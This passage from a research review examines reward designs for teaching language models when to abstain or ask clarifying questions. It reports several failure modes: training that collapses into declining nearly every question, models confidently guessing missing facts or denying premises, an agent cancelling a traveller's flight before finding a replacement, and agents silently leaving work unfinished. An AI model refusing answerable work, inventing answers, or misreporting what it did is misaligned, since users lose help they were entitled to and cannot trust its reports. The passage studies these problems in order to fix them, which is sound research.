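Granite went from rarely abstaining to usually abstaining as the threshold rose above its average accuracy. Qwen's average accuracy was above every threshold in the table, and it didn't abstain on more than half of the questions at any of them.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's all-or-nothing behaviour may not be typical. Mohamadi and colleagues found that models trained on logic puzzles with penalties from 1 to 5 declined to answer 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so updates don't always affect easy and hard puzzles equally. The length of the run also matters. With λ = 10, their model declined 97% of the easy puzzles at around step 80 but only 10% by step 300. If they had stopped at step 100, the result would have looked much like the collapse in the mathematics experiment. Bottman and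 Oblomkov stopped their runs at step 100 and had only one or two at each penalty.

As a remedy, they suggest starting with a reward that favours attempts and making it stricter once the model has improved. For abstention, this would mean starting with a small λ and raising it later. In three runs on the logic task that followed such a schedule, the model ended up attempting the proper proof on 78–82% of the relevant problems, compared with 20–47% when the strict reward applied from the start. They didn't try the schedule with "I don't know" responses.

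### Setting the reward for each question

Another remedy is to make abstaining worth more on questions the model is likely to get wrong. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia in several steps.

Their comparison with a fixed reward shows how easily training can collapse. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B with 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. By the derivation, the model should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. It answered 49% of the questions correctly when trained without a reward for abstaining, but abstained on 99.9% when trained with the 0.05 reward.

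GRPO's scaling may be partly responsible. An untrained agent's searches often fail. If four attempts in a group of five end in wrong answers and one abstains, the abstaining attempt gets an advantage of +2.0. A right answer in its place would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between the reward of 0.05 for abstaining and the reward of 1 for a right answer. Abstaining is also much easier to learn than a search that takes several steps.

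The researchers' method, AWA-RL, sets the reward in three steps:

1. A copy of the model that has trained without a reward for abstaining attempts each question, which gives an estimate of p, its chance of being right.
2. The basic reward for abstaining is 1 − p^γ. The developer chooses γ, the "courage" factor, between 0 and 1, and a lower value encourages answering.
3. During training, the program lowers the reward if the model abstains more often than expected across a whole batch of questions, and raises it if the model abstains less often.

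With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.07 on a question the model gets right 70% of the time and 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. Before the adjustment in step 3, answering and abstaining break even when the model has about a 25% chance of being right.

The table gives results for agents that first imitated 5,000 example searches, which also prevented the fixed reward from causing a collapse:

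| Reward for abstaining | Answered correctly | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed, 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 69.9% |

AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 beat the fixed reward of 0.2 on both correct answers and precision. With γ = 0.5, it performed about the same as a fixed reward of 0.4. Its advantage was clearest without the example searches, where it answered 45.9% of the questions correctly and abstained on 24.6% instead of nearly all of them. However, the estimates of p come from before this training, so they become outdated as the model changes, as R-Tuning's labels do. The batch adjustment can correct the overall level of abstention but not an outdated estimate for one question.

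*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids outdated estimates by using the attempts in the current group. It calculates the usual advantages from TruthRL's reward, then adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the share of the group's answers, excluding abstentions, that are right. If a group of eight has two abstentions, one right answer and five wrong ones, p is 1/6 and each abstention gains 0.67. If five answers are right and one is wrong, each abstention loses 0.67.

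Adding this amount to the reward itself would raise the group's average reward on hard questions and so weaken the reinforcement of rare correct answers. When the researchers tried it, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

TruthRL's reward already favours abstaining when fewer than half the answers in a group are right, although Pan and colleagues argue that it treats all questions as equally difficult. The adjustment in their method, TIAR, changes sign at the same point, so it strengthens the existing incentive without changing which questions the model should decline.

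The results don't show a clear benefit of TIAR over TruthRL. TIAR had a higher abstention F1 on 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, which is about what we would expect by chance. The TIAR paper claims the best F1 in five of six categories, but that count combines wins from two base models and includes two ties. Each result comes from a single training run of 20 steps.

### Answering first, then stating confidence

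An and Xu's method, FiSCoRe, has the model answer every question and then add "sure" or "unsure". "Unsure" counts as abstaining, and a developer can hide those answers from users. During training, the model answers each question ten times, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. A reply earns a confidence reward if it says "sure" and at least five answers agree with it, or if it says "unsure" and fewer than five do. A correct answer earns a separate reward.

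This design should make a total collapse less likely, because a model that always says "unsure" still produces answers and still earns rewards for the right ones. It also transferred better than R-Tuning. The table shows the share of questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly after training only on the fill-in-the-blank facts:

| Questions | Original model | R-Tuning | FiSCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
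| Fill-in-the-blank facts | 48.8% | 40.5% | 59.4% |
| General knowledge | 68.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% |
| Questions typed into Google | 37.1% | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| Science exams | 65.3% | 14.6% | 52.4% |

R-Tuning was better at abstaining on the kind of question it had trained on, with an abstention F1 of 79.6 against 67.1. FiSCoRe's weakness is that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times still earns the confidence reward for saying "sure", although it misses the reward for a right answer. Unstated conventions are likely to cause this. If all ten attempts assume calendar quarters, their agreement isn't evidence of what the user meant.

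### Declining and naming what is missing

A bare "I don't know" leaves the user to work out what went wrong. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trains a model to decline and then explain what prevents an answer. In one example, the task is to find x² + y, but the problem includes only an equation for x and doesn't define y. If the model replies that y is undefined, the user can supply it.

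They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 examples of this behaviour, then applied GRPO to a mixture in which about 30% of the problems had no answer. A correctly formatted reply earns 1 point, plus:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable problem | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable problem | n/a | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the reply also correctly names what is missing |

A small language model compares the explanation with a reference. On the researchers' own test, the trained model declined and gave the right reason on 55.1% of unanswerable problems, up from 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, did so on 46.5%.

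The extra reward for the reason explains little of this, since the figure was still 50.2% without it. Fine-tuning on the example replies mattered much more. When the researchers skipped it, the figure was only 8.5%, even though the model declined nearly as often. A model that starts out unable to explain a refusal rarely produces an explanation that GRPO could reinforce.

Each problem needs a label for whether it has an answer, and those without one also need a reference explanation. Liang and colleagues also left out requests whose wording has several readings, so their method covers a missing number in a calculation better than an ambiguous word such as "quarterly".

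### Better judgement or more caution?

As with selectivity for clarifying questions, what matters is the gap between how often a model declines questions it should decline and how often it declines the rest. Caution moves both rates together, while better judgement widens the gap. The experiments behind Abstain-R1 allow this comparison:

| Qwen2.5-3B | Declined unanswerable | Declined answerable | Gap | Answerable solved |
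|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.4% | 18.8% | −9.4 points | 48.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 34.6 points | 55.4% |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.2 points | 46.1% |
| Abstain-R1, penalty of 1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 47.7 points | 57.2% |
| Abstain-R1, no unanswerable problems in training | 4.4% | 0.5% | 3.9 points | 67.5% |

Training on examples of both kinds greatly improved judgement. The penalty for needless abstention, by contrast, lowered both rates by about 15 points and left the gap almost unchanged, so it mostly adjusted the balance. Judgement also had a cost, because the model that never saw an unanswerable problem in training solved 10 points more of the answerable ones. (The untrained model's starting point is uncertain. On another test, SelfAware, it declined 82% of the unanswerable questions.)

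Reinforced Hesitation shows both effects. On the mathematics problems, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 1 removed about five wrong answers for each right one lost, which reflects good judgement if the model's underlying ability stayed the same. Raising it from 1 to 10 removed about seven right answers for each wrong one, which reflects mainly caution, though the higher penalty justifies it.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests abstention on facts that neither the model nor its documents could contain. It is built from a wiki about the video game Minecraft and has 700 questions that pages from before April 2025 can answer and 300 about later additions. One of the 300 is about how much protection copper horse armour gives, but the old pages describe only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour.

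Gemma 4 31B replied that the text didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour wasn't a recognised item and would give 0 points, when the true value is 4. Thakur and colleagues call Qwen's answer a premise denial and don't count it as abstaining, because an item missing from old pages may still exist. A reward that accepted any refusal could reinforce such denials.

Models abstained correctly more often in 38 of 40 configurations when given relevant pages. Letting them request up to two more rounds of searching significantly reduced correct abstention in 30 of the 40, while answer accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. This is worrying for research agents because the extra searching made models more willing to answer when they should have abstained.

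### Stopping a task partway

A model that only answers questions does no harm by waiting until the last moment to say "I don't know", but an agent that changes things may have to stop earlier. The models in *AgentAbstain*, for example, should have stopped before they cancelled a traveller's flight.

Suppose the traveller values a seat on the new flight at 1, keeping the old flight at 0 and having neither at −3. If the agent has a probability p of finding a seat, cancelling first is worth p − 3(1 − p), which beats doing nothing only when p is above 75%. Looking for a seat first and cancelling only after finding one is worth p, which is better than cancelling first unless a seat is certain. The agent doesn't need to estimate its chances accurately if it does the reversible work first.

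A reward based on the final message can't teach this order, because an agent that reported failure with the old flight intact would get the same 0 as one that reported failure after cancelling it. The reward has to depend on the state of the user's bookings or files when the agent finishes. It also has to distinguish openly refusing from silently leaving the work unfinished, which GLM-5.3 often did in AM-BENCH.

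AWA-RL comes closest to training this skill, because its agent decides during a series of searches whether to give up. But searching changes nothing for the user, so the reward doesn't need to account for what the agent has already done. Longer tasks would also make an agent more likely to refuse too early. An agent that completes each step correctly 98% of the time, and can't repair mistakes, finishes a 40-step task only 45% of the time. With λ = 1, it would refuse if it applied the rule at the start. Yet after 20 successful steps, its chance of finishing would be 67%. If the agent can recognise a failed step and undo its work, it loses only time by starting, and it should decide again before each action that it can't reverse.

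## Do completion rewards train the asking away?

An agent that learns only from whether it finished the task may learn to stop asking, because a question finishes nothing. This would explain why agents that can ask useful questions seldom do so. The argument has four premises:

1. During reinforcement learning, developers score agents only on whether they complete the task.
2. Usually nobody is there to answer, so a question earns nothing, while a guess sometimes pays.
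3. Reinforcement learning therefore makes guessing more likely and asking less likely.
4. The habit carries over to ordinary use, where a user is present and could have answered.

Completion rewards also can't train away much asking if the model almost never asked before reinforcement learning.

### The quarterly table in three settings

Suppose again that the right table uses calendar quarters in 70% of cases, and that the right table earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Whether the reward favours asking depends on what happens after the question:

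| Setting in training | Guess calendar | Ask | Better choice | Average GRPO advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers | 0.70 | 0 | Guess | −1.4 |
| A user answers, and questions are free | 0.70 | 1.00 | Ask | +0.6 |
| A user answers, and a question costs 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 | Ask | −0.8 |

The last column applies to a group of five attempts in which four guess calendar quarters and one asks. If nobody answers, the asking attempt scores 0. When the task calls for fiscal quarters, the four guesses also score 0, so the group provides no training signal. When it calls for calendar quarters, the guesses score 1 and the asking attempt gets an advantage of −2.0. Since 70% of the tasks call for calendar quarters, its average advantage is −1.4.

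When the user answers and questions carry no penalty, the same completion reward that pushed the model away from asking in the earlier setting pushes it towards asking. Asking gets +2.0 on the fiscal tasks, while every attempt on the calendar tasks gets 1, so there is nothing to learn from them. A small penalty per question makes the reward push the model away from asking again, as in the opening example, even though asking is still the better choice.

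The reward of 0 for asking when nobody answers also assumes that the training program ends the attempt when the agent asks a question. The program could instead reply automatically that no user is available and that the agent should use its judgement. The agent could then guess calendar quarters and earn 0.70 on average, the same as if it had never asked. The reward would no longer discourage questions, except through any penalty for the extra step.

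Only some training tasks may include a user. If the agent can't tell which ones do, asking without a penalty beats guessing only when somebody answers in more than 70% of attempts. If the prompt states whether a user is available, the agent can learn to ask when one is and guess otherwise.

### How developers score tasks

The clearest evidence of completion-only scoring comes from benchmarks rather than training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined how ten popular benchmarks score "I don't know" answers. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's code change passes the program's tests. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented facts.

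Abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading or an ordinary outcome reward. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. The guessing model scores 64 and the abstaining model scores 60, even though the guessing model gave 36 wrong answers and the abstaining model gave none. Kalai and colleagues point out that this kind of grading also gives no credit for asking for clarification.

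Kalai and colleagues argue that optimising models for such benchmarks may encourage guessing. That is plausible, but a developer can report a benchmark score without using the benchmark's grading as a training reward. Some open training recipes do reward only checkable results in their final stage. Anthropic, however, says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so its training probably rewards more than completion.

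The analysis also leaves out ambiguous requests. In one example, a user who means landlines asks about phones, and the model answers about mobile phones. Kalai and colleagues don't count this as an error, because nothing in the request or the answer shows that the answer is wrong. They suggest extending the analysis to cover such hidden context. Their result therefore supports the claim that ordinary grading rewards guesses about facts, but it applies to guesses about a user's intention only by analogy.

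The paper's proposed remedy also encourages abstaining more than asking. Each test question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but by its own formula it is 3.) The penalty λ in Reinforced Hesitation works the same way. A clarifying question would still earn 0, the same as "I don't know", because nobody replies to it, so a test would have to supply replies to reward asking.

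It is harder to establish what share of leading developers' training tasks include someone who can answer the agent's questions. By the calculation above, whether completion rewards make agents ask more or less depends on that share. Mathematics problems and coding tasks with automatic tests need no user, and adding one makes training slower and more expensive. But many of the methods described above train agents with simulated users, and customer-service tasks nearly always need one.

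### Before and after training on mathematics

The most direct test of whether a completion reward removes a useful habit measures how often models say "I don't know", rather than how often they ask questions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. They compared how each model responded to unsolvable problems before and after this training.

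All four models declined fewer of these problems after training. On a set of word problems that people had labelled as unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The rate fell even though the prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

In one example, someone has written consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erased one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem says that the numbers start at 1, which makes it solvable, but the altered version leaves this out. Instead of declining to answer the altered version, a model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and guessed 37.

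Every problem in the standard training set had an answer, so guessing a missing fact never earned a reward. The reward discouraged declining only solvable problems, but the models then declined fewer unsolvable ones too. This fits Bottman and Oblomkov's account of how an update on one problem spreads to others. An agent trained only on complete coding tasks might stop asking questions in the same way, even though none of those tasks called for one.

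Shi and colleagues also replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. The language model o3-mini wrote these by altering ordinary problems, for example by deleting a key fact or making it vague. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 87% were correctly altered.

| Model | Declined unanswerable problems, standard training | Declined them, 10% unanswerable in training | Competition problems solved, standard training | Solved, 10% unanswerable in training |
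|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 70% | 70% |

Three of the models learned to decline most of the unanswerable problems while still solving nearly as many of the others as before. The smallest model learned only when at least 30% of its training problems were unanswerable, and making 1% of them unanswerable had little effect on the other three. The habit of declining was therefore fairly easy to restore or teach, but it took more than a handful of examples.

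The results outside mathematics are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from declining 9% of unanswerable factual questions to 99%. But Shi and colleagues didn't report how often it declined answerable ones, so it may have learned to decline almost anything that wasn't mathematics.

This experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can favour guessing when a refusal earns nothing. It can't show whether training also favours guessing over asking clarifying questions, because the scoring program counted only the exact words "I don't know" as declining. A reply that asked for the first number on the blackboard would have been scored as a failure to decline.

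### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Kirichenko and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length before answering are less likely to abstain when they should, though one might expect them to notice missing facts more often. On average, the two reasoning models they tested abstained 24% less in such cases than the ordinary instruction-following models they were built from. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, where their other answers had improved.

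Both reasoning models in this comparison, a version of Llama 70B and s1.1, learned by imitating reasoning written by other models. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which developers often cite as the source of reasoning ability. The models may have learned a style in which every problem ends in a definite answer.

The Tülu 3 models are better evidence, because their developer released a copy after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation improved abstention in most categories, and that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards then reduced it. The pattern was broadly similar in the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

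Results differed for questions whose context lacked a fact the model needed, one of the categories closest to an underspecified instruction. On these questions, abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before the model received any reward for right answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few such questions. The fine-tuning examples may therefore have reduced abstention here more than the completion reward did.

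Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models in September 2026, in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They tested seven reasoning models on questions with and without a valid answer. All seven were better at answering than at abstaining, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The gap was larger in reasoning models than in their instruction-tuned counterparts, but it is an imperfect measure of lost abstention because it also grows when a model gets better at answering.

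The models often mentioned the gap early in their written reasoning. They needed at most about a quarter of the text to identify what was missing, but they went on reasoning and often estimated the missing number. The reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues studied similarly expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Both results suggest that the models kept some ability to notice a gap but lacked the habit of acting on it.

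Tsvilodub and colleagues then tried to fix this with reinforcement learning. Their reward, SURE, gives credit for the right response and takes some away for reasoning that continues after the model has noticed the gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model first mentions the missing information in sentence 5 but continues to sentence 20 before correctly abstaining, it earns 0.625. If it correctly abstains after sentence 6, it earns 0.917.

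The reward raised abstention, but so did two simpler ones that the researchers used for comparison:

| Reward | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Average length of reasoning on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | n/a | 1,261 tokens |
| Right response only | −2 points | 1,170 tokens |
| Right response, with a penalty for length | −9 points | 243 tokens |
| SURE | −3 points | 591 tokens |

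Shorter reasoning can't be the main reason for the improvement, because training with only the reward for a correct response also raised abstention, and it shortened the reasoning by just 7%. The training data is a more likely cause. About 60% of the questions had no valid answer, and abstaining on those counted as correct.

An outcome reward therefore doesn't have to suppress abstention. It did in Shi and colleagues' experiment when every training problem had an answer, but it increased abstention here, where most questions called for it. The developer's definition of success and choice of training tasks matter more than whether the reward depends only on the outcome.

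### What happens when a user answers

Clarifying questions should fare better than refusals under an outcome reward, because an answered question can lead to a correct result. Li and colleagues' experiments with financial tables fit this expectation. Their fine-tuned model never asked questions. Reinforcement learning with a simulated user and no reward for asking raised its ask rate, but only to 8.7%.

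Another result from the same study suggests that imitation stopped the model from asking. Li and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, given a prompt that let it choose between asking and answering, asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any completion reward, it asked for clarification on none. The prompts differed before and after fine-tuning, which may explain part of the drop. The model also lost little judgement, since it had asked more often about clear questions than ambiguous ones.

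In the shopping game, the models in all five GRPO runs kept asking a first question despite a penalty of 0.1 per question, although one stopped asking a second. Khebour and Krishnaswamy also penalized moving too far from the fine-tuned model, which may have preserved the habit of asking. Longer training, or a weaker penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, could reduce asking further.

A developer may also want fewer questions. Gkountouras and Titov (2025), in *Clarification as Supervision*, trained a small model that describes images to a larger one, which can't see them and has to solve mathematics problems about them. If the description leaves something out, the larger model can ask. The reward for the description is:

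- 1 if the larger model gets the right answer without asking
- 0.7 if it gets the right answer after asking
- 0 if its answer is wrong

The reduced reward encourages descriptions that make questions unnecessary. A frozen copy of the describing model answers the questions, so the model in training can earn more only by giving a better initial description. When the larger model had to work from the description alone, training raised its average accuracy by 4.4 points with one describing model and 3.3 with another, compared with their untrained versions. When the researchers allowed questions again, the larger model asked up to 39% fewer.

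AC-RL trains the model that supplies the information and leaves the model that asks unchanged, so it doesn't train an agent to stop asking. The questions disappear because the information is already there, as if the person who requests the quarterly table had learned to write "fiscal quarters".

The same reward would have a very different effect if a developer used it to train the agent that asks. Asking about the quarterly table would lead to the right result and earn 0.70, the same as guessing calendar quarters. If 80% of users meant calendar quarters, guessing would earn more. But if answering a question reduces the result's value to a user by only 0.05, that user is better off being asked unless one reading has a probability above 95%. An agent trained with this reward would therefore guess whenever the likelier reading had a probability between 70% and 95%, even though this user would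 prefer a question.

### Whether the habit reaches real users

An agent that learns to guess when no user is available might still ask when one is. In the abstention experiments, after Shi and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics, the models also declined fewer unanswerable factual questions, which shows that habits can spread from one subject to another. But those questions came in the same form as the training problems, with no user to consult, so the results don't show whether a model would keep guessing if it knew a user was present.

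Prompting results provide some evidence that rewarding completion would not always train the asking away. If a prompt can partly reverse a model's habit of not asking, the habit is closer to a default than to a lost ability. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models without much loss of precision. Instructions and a different agent program also led models to ask many more questions in the coding tests described earlier.

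A model's default of guessing can be strong enough to override instructions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

In real use, agents also work both with and without someone available to reply. Claude Code often stops to ask during interactive sessions, while the agents in AM-BENCH, which worked unattended, seldom did. This fits with agents adapting to whether anyone can reply, although the models and tasks also differ. An agent may also guess when a user is available if the product wrongly tells it that nobody can answer, as Claude Code's instructions did by Milco's account. In that case, the agent may simply be following its instructions.

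Developers' statements about intended behaviour can't answer the question either. Anthropic's statement that it trains Claude to ask describes an aim, and an instruction to keep working describes what a product needs in one setting. The same model could receive both, and neither shows how a reward for finished tasks changed how often it asks.

### Three causes of a low ask rate

A finished model that rarely asks may have got there in three different ways, which call for different remedies:

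| What happened in training | Ask rate before | Ask rate after | What should raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned to ask | Near zero | Near zero | Examples that contain questions, then a reward |
| The model unlearned asking | High | Low, even where a free question would help | Tasks in which somebody answers |
| A price discouraged asking | High | Lowest where an answer would help least | A lower price |

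Many open models seem to belong in the first row, such as the two smallest that Wang and colleagues trained on incomplete mathematics problems. A model can also start guessing before it has received any reward. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will produce some plausible falsehoods even if its training text contains no errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

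The fall in "I don't know" replies after mathematics training supports the idea that models unlearn abstention, as do results from the last training stage of the Tülu models. There is much less evidence that models unlearn asking questions in the same way. Shaikh and colleagues observed a decline in follow-up questions, but it came from preference optimisation, not from a reward for completed tasks.

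With GRPO, a model also unlearns asking more slowly as its questions become rarer. If it asks in 10% of its attempts, 41% of groups of five attempts contain at least one question that training can discourage. At 1%, only 5% do. A completion reward may therefore leave a small probability of asking. This would matter to a developer who later wanted the model to ask again, because occasional questions probably allowed Li and colleagues' model to learn to ask.

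A penalty for asking can be a good reason to ask less. The model that Berant and colleagues trained asked fewer questions as the stated penalty rose, as they intended. The penalty becomes a problem if it is larger in training than the inconvenience to real users, as in the example with the 0.7 reward, or if the scaling in GRPO exaggerates a small penalty. Temporarily lowering the penalty and measuring the ask rate again would help distinguish a model that is responding to the penalty from one that has unlearned asking, since the latter may not ask more.

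### The experiment that would decide it

Researchers could test the argument directly by taking an agent that asks at the right times, rewarding it only for completing tasks, and measuring how often it asks before and after training. It is unclear whether anyone has published this experiment with nobody available to answer the agent's questions. The closest results are about models saying "I don't know", or come from training that includes a simulated user or penalizes each question.

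A good version would train several copies from the same starting point:

- One copy works on incomplete tasks, and nobody answers its questions.
- One works on the same tasks with a user who answers for free.
- One has the same user but pays a small charge per question.
- One works only on complete tasks, as in the standard mathematics training.

Every copy would then face the same mixture of complete and incomplete tasks, once with a user and once without. If the argument is right, the copy that worked alone in training should ask less even when its prompt says someone can answer. If it asks again when a user is available, it has learned to adapt to the setting, and the concern about deployment is much weaker. The false-ask rate matters too, because a fall in both rates could mean the model only stopped asking needless questions.

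Some of the tools for measuring whether training reduces asking already exist. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) follows Qwen3-4B through reinforcement learning in text-based environments and measures how often it continues with its old actions after the researchers replace its task. The paper also includes a test in which the agent sees the original task only after asking a suitable question. A judge accepts the question only if it concerns an unresolved part of the goal that the original task would settle. Questions about how to carry out the work or about facts the agent already has don't count. Running a test like this before and after training would give an ask rate that excludes empty requests for confirmation.

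Khebour and Krishnaswamy's fine-tuned shopping model would be a convenient starting point, because it already asks at the right times. Researchers could turn off the scripted user during training and turn it back on for the test. They would first need to remove the cue provided by the list's length.
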